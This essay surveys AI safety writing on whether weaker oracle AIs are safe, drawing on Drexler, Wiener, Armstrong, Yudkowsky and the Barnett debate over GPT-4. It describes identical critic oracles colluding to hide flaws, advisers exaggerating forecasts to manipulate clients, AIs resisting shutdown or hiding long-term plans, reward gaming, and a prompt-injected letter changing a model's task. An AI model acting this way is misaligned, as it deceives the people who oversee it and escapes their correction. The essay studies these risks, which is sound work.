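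In support, Drexler argues that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less likely it is to reach for things outside that task, though many writers assume the opposite. If developers reward both quality and economy, any computation spent on other matters is waste, and better training removes it. Such components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also uses Bostrom's claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence to support his own view. If that claim is true, a superintelligence can have the goal of translating this page and then stopping.

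On his view, the start of danger $c^*$ from the earlier sections depends on the kind of system $k$, so we can write it as $c^*(k)$. It is some finite level for an agent with open-ended goals, but there may be no such level for a translator of this sort if we consider only harm from its own aims.

The argument from economy has gaps. Suppose a translator spends a thousandth of its computation on something other than translating, while the developers' measurements of quality and computation vary by a hundredth from one trial to the next. Training may never remove the waste, because it is too small to show up in the measurements. Economy also discourages only those stray activities that don't improve the score. If clients rate the translations, a version that softens an insulting letter may earn higher marks than a faithful one, and harder training would then make the translator better at softening.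 The argument therefore holds only as far as the score measures the task, and a weak translator can be trained on a flawed score as easily as a strong one.

Drexler combines training with other controls. Developers can limit what a component knows, return it to a saved state after each job so that it accumulates no memories, and train it on a narrow set of tasks. These are forms of confinement, but he applies them to parts of a system during its design, whereas Yampolskiy tried to build a container for a finished mind. Drexler offers them as options and says experience will show which ones people need.

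### Which ability comes first?

Drexler also makes a claim about the order in which abilities arrive. In the usual story of a runaway AI, a system becomes superhuman by improving itself. It must therefore be good at building AI before it is good at modelling the whole world, forming ambitions to change it and carrying out a workable plan to seize control. If $a$ is the level at which systems become strong builders of AI, and $c^*$ covers only this kind of takeover, he is claiming that

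$$a \le c^*.$$

This lower bound comes with a reason, unlike the reassuring clause in the 2012 oracle paper. The reason is nearly true by definition, because in the story the dangerous skills come from self-improvement. The bound therefore doesn't cover a system that people have trained directly to persuade or to break into computers, which could be dangerous without being able to build anything.

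Drexler is concerned with the interval between $a$ and $c^*$. Developers who had a system that was good at building AI would first use it for ordinary development work, as they use every other new method, and could make whatever services they wanted. They would have little reason to seal the system up and let it remake itself. Good's 1959 paper made skill at building AI the trigger of the explosion, but for Drexler that skill makes the safer alternative available.

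Karnofsky expected almost the reverse of Drexler's order. He thought the important kind of self-improvement would arrive with strong general AI or after it, so any program capable of it would already be usable as a very powerful tool. Despite their different premises, both advise using the system for its answers instead of letting it act on its own. Both also need enough time between the system becoming useful and becoming dangerous for people to follow that advice. If an AI system that builds other AI could become a capable schemer over a weekend, its developers might never get to use it for ordinary work.

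### Can several oracles conspire?

The 2012 oracle paper considered checking one oracle against others, which fails if the oracles cooperate to deceive their owners. Some writers expected superintelligent agents to cooperate in this way, arguing that agents with the same knowledge, similar objectives and the same way of reasoning would in effect be one agent. Drexler replies that nobody has to build them alike. He thinks collusion is fragile and that a group can be trustworthy even if its members aren't individually trustworthy.

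He lists the conditions more compactly in a 2023 review of the report. The systems should differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles. Some should compete to propose solutions, and others to find what is wrong or misleading in the proposals. The critics should have no memory of earlier rounds, so that none can reward or punish another system for what it did before.

An example with invented numbers shows why these conditions help. An oracle proposes a design with a hidden flaw. If all five critics stay silent, they and the oracle share a gain of 100 equally, or about 16.7 each. A critic that exposes the flaw gets 10 instead. If a critic thinks each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all four do is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. Its expected gain from silence is then only 6.8, so it should speak. If it puts each chance at 95 per cent, the expected gain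 is 13.6 and it should stay silent. With ten critics, each share falls to about 9, so speaking is better even if the others are certain to stay silent.

This fails if the ten critics are identical copies and know it. Each can reason that the others will do whatever it does. If it speaks, they all speak, and if they have to split the reward, each gets 1. If it stays silent, it gets 9, so the copies conspire without communicating. Adding more copies doesn't make the owners safer, but one really different critic might ruin the scheme.

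Critics can also miss flaws by honest mistake. If five independent critics each overlook one flaw in five, all of them miss the same flaw about three times in ten thousand. If they come from the same basic model and share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of flaws, all five miss at least 5 per cent. In 2023 Drexler thought that developers could make language models diverse through training and prompting, and he noted that memory and communication between models are optional. Different prompts alone probably wouldn't remove a shared blind spot, since the underlying model would still have the same gaps in its knowledge.

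Drexler thinks independent review, competing proposals and deliberate attacks on a design keep working up to the superintelligent level, because the critics can improve along with the proposers. These checks need only a rough balance between the two sides, unlike the decoy test in the 2012 paper, which becomes useless as the oracle gets cleverer. Here too, he makes safety depend on how people arrange systems rather than on how capable each one is.

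### Advice that works and advice that persuades

An adviser has a reason to manipulate its client if its score depends on what the client does. Drexler distinguishes the goal of getting good results from the goal of giving advice that would have good results if the client followed it.

Suppose a town council asks an AI adviser how to reduce flood damage. The adviser could recommend moving 300 houses off the flood plain, which would save £100 million, or raising the river wall, which would save £40 million. The council dislikes moving people, so there is only a 20 per cent chance that it would move the houses, but a 90 per cent chance that it would raise the wall. The adviser could raise the chance of moving the houses to 60 per cent by recommending it and exaggerating the forecast of deaths.

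| Recommendation | Chance the council follows it | Saving if followed | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wall, honest forecast | 90% | £40m | £36m |
| Move the houses, honest forecast | 20% | £100m | £20m |
| Move the houses, exaggerated forecast | 60% | £100m | £60m |

If the developers trained the adviser to have its advice accepted, it recommends the wall. If they trained it to produce the largest expected saving, it tells the council to move the houses and exaggerates. This is the awkward case, because the adviser lies to benefit the town. If they trained it on the saving that would follow if the council agreed, it recommends moving the houses and gains nothing by exaggerating, since the honest and exaggerated versions both score £100 million.

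It has nothing to lose either. The third goal removes a motive to deceive but doesn't add a motive to be honest, so the developers still have to reward accurate forecasts separately. And four times out of five the council will ignore the honest recommendation and let the houses flood. Drexler proposes that the oracle lay out several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. The council would then see both the houses and the wall, and would probably build the wall knowing what it had given up.

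"The saving if followed" is also hard to measure. Suppose the adviser serves a hundred towns, half of which would save £100 million by moving houses and half only £20 million. If they all follow the advice, the average saving is £60 million. If the developers count only the towns that followed it, the adviser can raise the average to £100 million by talking the second half out of moving, so it again has a motive to manipulate them. To avoid this, the developers have to score the predicted saving for every town, whether or not it moves its houses, and nobody can check that prediction in a town that did nothing.

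Even a simple program can learn from its ratings to flatter or alarm people, so this danger doesn't require superintelligence. Whether lying helps the program depends on the goal it is given.

Drexler recognises that market competition may undo careful training. Two firms might both train AI advisers on the results their advice would produce if followed, and one might then let its reports become a little more agreeable, telling councils that their existing plans are nearly right. If councils renew contracts with the firm whose reports they enjoy, that firm grows and the other copies it or closes. This can happen even if the programs are quite stupid and none of them has planned anything.

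### The risks that services keep

Drexler expects AI services to bring many dangers, and most of those he lists could come from fairly weak systems. He writes that people with bad intentions can already use AI services to do harm, and that better services would let them do more but would also help defenders. Useful services can disrupt other people's businesses, jobs, privacy or military security. A few people profit from making games more addictive and from spreading messages that are appealing but untrue, and their customers welcome what harms them. He thinks this last problem may be intractable, because fixing it would involve overruling people's choices.

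He drew his examples of disruption and addiction from the AI of 2019, so these dangers can arise before superintelligence. They get worse as AI becomes more capable, but also as more people use it, as with the begging letters.

Drexler ties danger to a level of capability, at least typically, in one case, the building of dangerous agents. He describes services at the superintelligent level that people could use to make general, self-modifying agents, and says these might threaten humanity's existence if nobody constrained them properly. A weaker service could build a weaker agent, such as a program that tries to make as much money as it can, and he regards people who want such programs as a particularly difficult problem.

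Drexler also worries that services could combine by accident into something like an agent. One service might choose which products to display, another might set prices, and a third might write messages to customers who haven't returned. Each does a bounded job and passes its results to the next. Over a year, as each service adjusts to what was profitable for the others, the loop could come to act like a single agent that exploits lonely people to sell them things. Drexler says that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he asks for more study of when such behaviour arises. He doesn't say how capable the services would have to be, and the example doesn't seem to require any particular level of ability.

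This concession supports an objection to the whole model. If the services together can do everything a general agent could, and a smooth interface makes them look like one assistant, the two may seem to differ only in description. Drexler answers that they differ in structure. People can test the parts, replace them, set them against one another and limit what each one remembers, which they can't do with a sealed mind that modifies itself. But he has to assume that people will keep doing this. A firm under pressure could drop the critics and keep the interface, and its customers might not notice for years.

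### The pull towards agents

Yudkowsky had objected to Karnofsky that software usually doesn't offer advice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People tend to notice the programs that consult them, but those are a small fraction of the total. When consulting a person has more drawbacks than benefits, designers leave the person out.

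A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that an oracle relies on slow humans to act on its answers, so its owners could be overrun by a rival whose robots act on their own. Karnofsky also responded to a version of this argument. He said that a programmer who launches an agent to win a race is already ignoring ordinary caution, and wouldn't slow down to use a theory of friendly goals either. He thought the answer was security measures that stop people from launching such agents. That is a fair point against Yudkowsky's programme, but it implies that people with good tools could still be tempted to launch agents.

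Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed can decide the outcome in a battle or a market, so he expects people to hand over tactical control despite the risk. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and a system able to make an excellent decision could just as well propose it to a person. He also expects, plausibly, that senior people will want to keep their authority. The weakness in this argument is that many small tactical decisions can add up to a strategy. For example, a firm whose trading programs make a million choices a day could become a large lender to one country without anyone having asked its directors.

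Critics had also told Drexler that building many separate systems could cost more than building one. He replied that they were imagining cutting a unified mind into pieces, which would indeed be expensive, whereas engineers start with components and join them. He concluded that general agents would be harder to build than services, riskier and no more useful, so people would have little incentive to build them. Even so, he thought people would probably build one unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many dreamed of doing so. He hoped that superintelligent services would come first and that people would use them to strengthen their defences, so that no later agent could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

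Large language models soon cast doubt on the argument about cost. OpenAI published its first GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report came out, and by 2023 a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In his review that year, Drexler admitted that he had expected specialised systems to do these jobs, and that the new models were far from anything he had anticipated. He accepted that they significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim about the complexity of general agents, and that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still saw no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than a set of task-focused ones, but he continued to expect that people would build such an agent.

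He thought the broader model had held up well. Companies adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, so generality made specialisation easier. The models had learned a great deal about the world by reading, without acting in it, which supported his separation of learning from doing. They had also acquired a fair idea of what people approve of. An AI that at least tried to serve people could use that knowledge to recognise that coercive brain surgery was unacceptable, and he observed that most of the disaster scenarios in the literature involve felonies.

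Drexler's most worrying observation about language models, also in the review, is that they can play the part of an AI that has goals, even though they showed that intelligence can exist without goals. Depending on the prompt, a model might translate a letter or propose a plan for conquering the world. He wrote in 2023 that models able to imitate many sorts of people could readily try to act out the worst sort of agent, whether or not there was a rational case for it.

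His translator was safe because its developers fixed the task before anyone used it. With a language model, the person typing can change the task, and this can change the kind of system $k$. The start of danger $c^*(k)$ depends on that kind. A hospital that installs a model to translate patients' letters has a bounded service as long as the letters are ordinary. If a letter contains instructions to behave as something else, and the model follows them, the hospital has a different kind of system with the same ability.

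## Did any of these writings say that weaker oracles would be safe?

Only Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave a general assurance about weaker oracles. Their 2012 paper describes less capable systems as unlikely to pose much of a threat. Other writers who mentioned weak machines made narrower claims, for instance that a box might contain one. Many writers didn't discuss whether weak machines would be safe. A few, the earliest in 1960, thought that machines no cleverer than people could already do serious harm.

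### Sorting the authors

Besides the 2012 paper, three sets of remarks offer some reassurance. Two are about confinement: the concession on Yudkowsky's box page that a box "might work" for a dumber-than-human AI, and Chalmers's hope for early systems that people only watch. The third is about the machines themselves. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of a wiki on AI alignment that he largely wrote, Yudkowsky thought the learning programs of the day were "nowhere near the point that they'd try to resist" if someone pressed the off-switch. He gave a reason, which the 2012 paper didn't do for its reassuring clause, but his claim covers only resistance to being switched off.

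The largest group wrote about strong machines and did not claim that weak ones were safe. Even Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a mind far faster than any person's. Yampolskiy wanted to let humanity "benefit from the superintelligence". The definition in LessWrong's *Oracle AI* begins with "a super-intelligent system", and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* concerns the alignment of "smarter-than-human systems". Good belongs here too. He described weaker machines at some length, but neither warned against them nor said they were safe.

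Bostrom expected weak systems to behave well, but he didn't call them safe. His remark that "when dumb, smarter is safer" was about accidents rather than the systems' aims. The decoys that "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) proposed for early oracles suggest some of the same doubt.

Karnofsky and Drexler thought a system's design mattered more for safety than its ability. Drexler said that bounded components, including superintelligent ones, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination."

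The remaining writings put some of the danger at lower levels of ability. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that machines often outperform people at particular tasks even when they "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wrote that "very weak manipulative Oracles exist today". According to Sotala, the level of ability at which an AI might stop cooperating could be anywhere from "very low to very high".

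| Text | Capability assumed | Claim about weaker systems | Argument for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Machines faster than people, not necessarily more intelligent | They can already cause disasters | Yes, from speed and late understanding |
| Good's 1965 article | Better than anyone at every intellectual activity | They would transform research and trade; no warning or assurance | None needed |
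| Vinge | A human mind running a million times faster | They would end drudgery, then jobs; nothing on whether they are safe to consult | None on safety |
| Yudkowsky's box page | Transhuman AI | A box "might work" for one | No |
| Chalmers | Human level up to superintelligence | Easier to confine, if people only watch | Yes, briefly |
| Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* | Superintelligence | No assurance | None needed |
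| *Thinking inside the box* | Human-equivalent or beyond | Unlikely to be much of a threat | No |
| Karnofsky | General AI, mainly far beyond people | Tools are safer than equally able agents | Yes for tools, not for weakness |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence, after a weak phase | They behave well but may have harmful aims | Yes, from incentives |
| *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* | Smarter than human | Some research could be left to them | No |
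| Arbital | A different ability for each problem | The programs of the day wouldn't resist shutdown | Yes, by naming the missing abilities |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | Arbitrarily superintelligent | Weak ones already manipulate; good designs for strong ones would cover them | Partly |
| Sotala | Very low to very high | Hostile systems of modest ability could kill millions | Yes, from races and weak defences |
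| Drexler | Services at every level | Misuse, addiction and disruption are possible | Yes, by examples |

Nobody in the table argues that weak oracles in general are harmless. The reasoned claims are either narrow reassurances or warnings.

### Machines too fast to criticise

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959, he argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control.

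Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest ones give fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces gained and how freely they can move, then make whichever move scores highest. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time and changes the weights to suit the ones it won. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had chosen every factor it could consider, but its tactics still surprised the people who played it. It was clumsy in the endgame, and similar programs played chess no better than a fair amateur. So a program needed only to be good at most of one board game to escape what Wiener called "completely effective control."

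A checkers program that surprises its author does no harm, but Wiener thought it quite possible that people would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, and they would learn whatever the rules of the games rewarded. To take invented numbers, if the rules gave ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deducted three for each city lost at home, destroying 20 bases at a cost of 30 cities would score 110 points, and staying at peace would score nothing. The machine would choose the war even though it would ruin the country, and it could do so without any understanding of politics or people.

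Wiener argued that someone may have a working off-switch and not know until too late that he should use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. This is a good objection to the most likely reason for the 2012 clause, that people can always switch off a machine less capable than themselves.

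His condition for danger can be written as an inequality. Let $t_u$ be the time people need to understand what a machine is doing, and $t_r$ the time before its effects become irreversible. People can't prevent the harm if

$$t_u > t_r.$$

Intelligence doesn't appear here, although a cleverer machine may well take longer to understand. Speed isn't essential either, as one of his examples suggests. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he finds out too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A bottle factory isn't too fast for human senses, and anyone could have counted the bottles in the warehouse.

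All these machines act, whereas an oracle prints its answer and waits. Its owner can make $t_r$ as long as he likes by taking more time to criticise the answer, but he may choose to keep it short. A trading firm that passes an oracle's recommendations straight to the exchange is in much the same position as the generals with the button. A doctor who reads every recommendation before signing a prescription is safer, but perhaps not if she has two hundred to sign and a minute for each. Whether the inequality holds for an oracle depends largely on how people use it, and even a very weak oracle could satisfy it if its users are rushed.

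Wiener did think that greater ability would make things worse. He compared the problem to slavery, where the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient. Complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, he wrote, and a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. He expected that as machines reached a "higher psychological level", the domination by machines that Samuel Butler had predicted in the previous century would come closer. He didn't say at what level it would arrive, and thought it unsafe to say exactly where the brain was superior to the machine. His article therefore describes a danger that already existed in 1960 and a larger one that would grow with ability.

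The forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with later discussions of AI risk. It quotes his passages on war games and on the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until he nearly drowns. Many of the later writers also imagined a servant that follows orders literally, but made it far more intelligent.

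### The weak oracles of 2017

Armstrong helped write the reassuring clause in 2012. In 2017, he and Xavier O'Rourke gave news aggregators as an example of a weak oracle that does some harm. These programs, which choose stories for each reader, manipulate their users by delivering news that reinforces what they already think.

The mechanism can be simple. Suppose a reader clicks on 12 per cent of the stories that agree with her and 8 per cent of those that don't. A program that only counts clicks, and shows more of whatever gets them, will eventually show her almost nothing but stories she agrees with, even though her original preference was mild. The 2012 and 2017 statements are compatible if the earlier one was about threats to humanity's future, since narrowing a reader's opinions is a much smaller harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke also hedged the 2017 statement with "in some sense", and cited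 no study of aggregators.

They then set these programs aside because nobody knew how powerful AI would become, how easily an oracle's answers could manipulate people, or how careful its users would be. To avoid guessing, they assumed the worst and treated the oracle as "arbitrarily super-intelligent". They reasoned that a solution for the hardest case could also assure safety in the easy ones. In *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the work, Armstrong likewise describes an oracle as a design for "potentially high power" AI. The worst-case reasoning is the plainest explanation in these writings of why an author would assume superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on weak systems being harmless.

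A safeguard that works in a hard case doesn't always work in an easier one, just as a fence that holds a bull may not hold a mouse. Whether the safeguards would also work for weaker oracles depends on the details of the two oracle designs.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's basic model, the oracle chooses one answer from a list. One answer eventually leads to its release and earns it a higher reward than any other, so any intelligent oracle chooses it. The simpler remedy is the low-bandwidth oracle. People draw up a list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", and leave out anything that might lead to an escape. This works equally well for weak and strong oracles because it limits what they can say, whatever their goals. The difficulty is judging which messages are safe. If people are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, the oracle has 32 to choose from. A question with 1,024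 possible answers needs 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that messages that are harmless separately could be dangerous when combined.

The other design is the counterfactual oracle. On rare occasions chosen at random, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits to find out what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. If $F$ is the true value, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, a suitable reward is

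$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The average squared error is smallest when $o$ is the expected value of $F$, so the oracle does best by answering honestly. Because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing the reader.

They tested this on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number $x$ between 0 and 25. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became $0.7x + 0.6o$, where $o$ was the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody saw its prediction, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on public predictions didn't, because publishing a prediction changed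 the profit.

The same formula suggests what would happen if the network learned from public predictions instead. It would keep adjusting until its prediction came true, which means

$$o = 0.7x + 0.6o, \qquad\text{so}\qquad o = 1.75x.$$

The network would predict 10.5 for the company that would have made 6 without the forecast, and the company would make 10.5. The forecasts would be perfectly accurate, and they would have raised every positive profit by three quarters. A network this small does not model investors. So an oracle can influence events without any of the abilities most of these writers worried about, although whether this does harm depends on what it predicts.

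A counterfactual version of the news aggregator also seems possible. On one day in a hundred, the program would choose stories but keep its choices hidden, the reader would pick from an unsorted page, and the program would score points for predicting her picks. If it were built to maximize only that day's score, it would gain nothing by narrowing her tastes. But a company that earns money from clicks would have little reason to build it. The promised safety in easy cases therefore depends on owners taking the precautions, and it covers only manipulation and escape. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" may be unable to escape but could still wrongly tell a doctor that two drugs are safe together.

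### A separate threshold for each problem

On Arbital, Yudkowsky followed the rule in *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty* that anyone who predicts difficult or dangerous behaviour from an AI should say what kind of ability is supposed to produce it. He didn't look for one level at which AI becomes dangerous.

Yudkowsky tied resistance to shutdown to two abilities. One is awareness of its situation, so that the AI knows it runs on a computer and will stop achieving its goals if somebody turns the computer off. The other is planning backwards from a goal through several different fields. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an AI with both abilities should be expected to start reasoning about how to prevent shutdown. Bees and beavers lack the second ability. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look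 at the other's work and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky thought the programs of his time had the same limitation. They could learn chess, Go or a range of Atari games, but they couldn't connect what they knew about one thing to another.

These abilities needn't arrive together. A program could have read that it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and say so when asked, but never use the fact in a plan. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might grasp its situation roughly, but well enough to have a motive to avoid shutdown, before it knew enough about phones or internet security to be any good at avoiding it. Goertzel's idea that a clumsy young AI would give itself away depends on there being such a period.

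He divided the thresholds into absolute ones, which don't depend on human ability, and ones relative to people. Situational awareness, planning and learning new fields are absolute. Persuading people better than any person could and improving too quickly for people to respond are relative. The human level, which the 2012 paper used as its lower bound, therefore has no special importance for the absolute thresholds. An AI could begin to resist shutdown well below human level or well above it.

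For planning, he also considered the range of actions that a system can search. An AI that chooses whichever action it predicts will make some result likely can find harmful strategies only within that range. An oracle's actions are its answers. If it has only three to choose from, it can hardly find a clever manipulation, however well it plans. If it can write a page of anything, even a weak search may turn up flattery, and a stronger one may find a lie that brings about the result three questions later. The short list protects the owner of a low-bandwidth oracle for the same reason.

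"Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) described oracles limited to one field as less risky, which is probably true of most fields but not of protein engineering. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can work out how proteins fold, design new ones, and go on to engineer molecular machines. He thought this could be decisive "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". Such a system could be an oracle that answers questions only about proteins.

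The list doesn't establish safe levels. Yudkowsky presents many of the abilities as sufficient for trouble, which in the notation used earlier gives upper bounds on $c^*$. Only the remark about the off-switch gives a lower bound, and he introduced the two abilities there with "e.g.", so there may be other ways for an AI to come to avoid being turned off. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for every minute of cleaning might learn to avoid the room where its owner usually turns it off, without knowing what an owner is. He also said that the thresholds weren't meant to show society when to start thinking about a problem, because people may need to have solved it by the time an AI gets the ability.

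One commenter on Arbital complained that Yudkowsky seemed to switch between saying that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and saying that most of the difficulty comes at intermediate levels, where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wanted methods of control that work across a wide range of ability. The complaint is fair, since a single list includes both a program that can see its own off-switch and one that can take over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000.

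### What silence about weak systems means

On one reading of this literature, if nearly every author who worried about oracles wrote about superintelligence, they presumably thought that weaker systems didn't need the warning. Someone could similarly conclude from a medicine label that says "see a doctor if you have taken more than eight tablets" that four are fine. On the other reading, superintelligence was the subject they chose, and we can't infer from that choice what they thought about weaker oracles.

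A warning label that gives a dangerous dose implies that smaller doses are safe, because its writer knows about smaller doses and expects some readers to take them. The 2012 paper similarly names the weaker systems it leaves out and says it considers them no threat. This is the best evidence that writers left out weaker oracles because they thought them safe, since it makes it more likely that some others had the same reason without writing it down.

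The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* offers slight further evidence that weaker systems would be safe. It limits itself to problems that are tractable, uncrowded, focused and impossible to outsource to forerunners of the smarter-than-human system. If people can hand some research problems to the forerunners, the forerunners must be safe enough to work with, though perhaps only under restrictions. The "uncrowded" criterion counts against this reading, because researchers who leave crowded problems to other people may well think them important.

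Armstrong gave a similar reason at the start of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He wrote that most discussion of the mechanisation of labour had been about AI up to the human level, and that there was no strong reason to think intelligence stopped there. He was writing about the part that others had neglected. He also passed over weaker systems when his evidence concerned them. He reported that Yudkowsky, "of human intelligence himself", talked his way out of the box in three games out of five, then concluded that a *superintelligent* AI isn't safe merely because it is in a box.

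This, together with the reason Armstrong and O'Rourke gave in 2017 for assuming the worst, is strong evidence for the second reading in Armstrong's case. He believed that existing programs manipulated people, said so in one sentence, and spent the rest of the paper on superintelligence. Without that sentence, a reader might have wrongly concluded that he thought weak oracles were harmless. Chalmers is another clear case, since his reasons for setting aside systems without goals weren't about their safety.

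If the authors who didn't mention weak systems usually thought them safe, we would expect most of those who did mention them to be reassuring. This is only a rough test, but most were not. The 2012 authors, Yudkowsky and Chalmers offered some reassurance, while Wiener, Sotala, Drexler and, more mildly, Armstrong and O'Rourke gave warnings. Good and Vinge did neither.

This test may over-represent warnings, because authors are more likely to mention weak systems when they have something to warn about. The reassurances also come mostly from one circle of writers who read and answered one another. Yampolskiy and MIRI's researchers were closer to that circle than to a mathematician lecturing in 1959, so the first reading is more plausible for them than it would seem from the overall count.

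Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that less capable systems were little threat. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed superintelligence, but not because they thought weaker oracles were safe. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asked writers to tie each danger to an ability so that nobody would have to guess. Vinge's essay doesn't show whether he would have trusted advice from a machine half as clever as the people confining it, and Yampolskiy's protocol for confining a superintelligence doesn't show what he thought of weaker systems. Both may have thought weaker oracles were safe, but it is fairer not to attribute that view to them, since they didn't write it down.

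Writings can also mislead readers about a subject they were never meant to discuss. If the oracle in nearly every story is a genius, readers may learn to treat genius as the sign of danger, and a program that gives a million people dull, slightly wrong advice won't remind them of anything they have read. A researcher could test this by showing people only Yudkowsky's box page and asking whether they would let a machine of average ability advise a hospital.

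## Do the assistants of 2025 and 2026 confirm or refute what was said of weaker systems?

In *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, Barnett complains that people who warned about AI around 2015 have learned too little from the assistants companies have built since. He says many of them expected that it would be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. He regards present language models as weak general AIs and thinks they follow our values quite well. People usually reply that the worry was never whether an AI would understand our values, only whether it would care about them. Barnett answers that he is talking about the models' behavior, because they actually carry out instructions as their users intend.

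Barnett and his critics were arguing about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One critic replied that Bostrom had predicted its good behaviour, since the AI in *Superintelligence* becomes easier to direct as it improves, until it is strong enough to seize power. Barnett thinks this reply works only if today's models are behaving well as part of a long plan, like the AI in Bostrom's sandbox, and he doesn't believe they are. He also points out that the reassuring accident figures in Bostrom's story come from narrow systems. He wouldn't have drawn any lesson from the fairly safe driverless cars of 2019, but GPT-4 is general in just the ways that Bostrom thought could be dangerous. It can explain what an off-switch is and what would happen if somebody used it, but this knowledge doesn't make it try to stay on.

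Yudkowsky's Arbital pages tied resistance to shutdown to two abilities, awareness of one's own situation and planning across several fields. GPT-4 could at least talk about its situation but had very little ability to plan in this way, so on that account nobody should have expected it to resist. Its lack of resistance is harder to reconcile with the simpler idea that any general AI that understands its off-switch will want to disable it.

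Barnett accepts that methods that work for GPT-4 may fail for a superintelligence. He doesn't claim that the problem is solved, only that people should be significantly more hopeful than they were.

### What good conduct counts against

The critic then reread the chapter and agreed that Bostrom's central example is an AI that pretends. But Bostrom also described an AI that sincerely tries to please its sponsor until it realizes it could do so by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The critic thought GPT-4 might be like that AI, not plotting but with values that aren't exactly what we want. A far more intelligent system with the same values might notice the difference and start to plot. The critic wasn't confident of this, and allowed that GPT-4's values might be close enough to ours to stay harmless at any level of intelligence. Barnett called this view reasonable, but still thought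 the failure of Bostrom's main example should change people's minds to some degree.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose someone gives equal chances to three possibilities: models like GPT-4 are safe and will remain safe as they improve, they are hiding a plan, or they are like the sponsor-pleaser, sincere but with a flaw that more intelligence would expose. Suppose also that 95 in 100 safe models and 95 in 100 sponsor-pleasers would have GPT-4's good record, but only 20 in 100 models hiding a plan would, because models as weak as GPT-4 would often slip up. After seeing the record, this person should lower the chance of a hidden plan from 33 per cent to about 10 and raise the other two to about 45 per cent each. Lasting safety has become more likely, as Barnett says, but it is still no more likely than the sponsor-pleaser's kind of flaw, as the critic says.

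Vladimir Nesov, another participant, thought the record was no evidence at all. In his view, the reasons for an AI to scheme exist whether or not a particular AI can act on them. An AI too weak to carry out a long plan would conclude that it should comply, and only a smarter AI could reach a different conclusion from the same reasons. On his view, the 20 in the example becomes 95, and all three possibilities keep their original probabilities.

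Nesov's position is consistent, but it applies to bad behaviour as well as good. If weak models that will later scheme behave exactly like weak models that won't, their bad behaviour is no more informative than their good behaviour. Someone who holds this position can't dismiss GPT-4's obedience and then cite a clumsy attempt at deception by a similar model as a warning. Goertzel would have denied the premise, because he expected a young AI with bad values to give itself away.

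### Knowledge before agency

The critics also answered that GPT-4 was the wrong kind of system. It knew a great deal about the world but was "only a tiny bit agentic". Nobody had trained it to pursue long-term goals, and it did so very badly when asked.

Under an older picture of how general AI would arrive, developers would train an agent on harder and harder video games and simulated worlds, then let it out into the real one. Such an AI would know how to pursue goals before it knew much about people, and when it first seemed nice it might already be pretending. Language models reversed that order. This gives researchers time to study the inner workings of knowledgeable models before those models can do much, and to use weaker models to watch over stronger ones.

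Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who carried on much of the argument, thought this was probably good news overall. He had assumed that Bostrom had no particular opinion about whether understanding or agency would come first. Barnett then quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* about a programmer who tries to give an AI human values, and Kokotajlo conceded that Bostrom seemed to expect the two to grow together. Bostrom should therefore find present models a welcome surprise. The exchange counts most clearly against the classic picture on the order in which abilities arrive, which several of the old arguments depended on.

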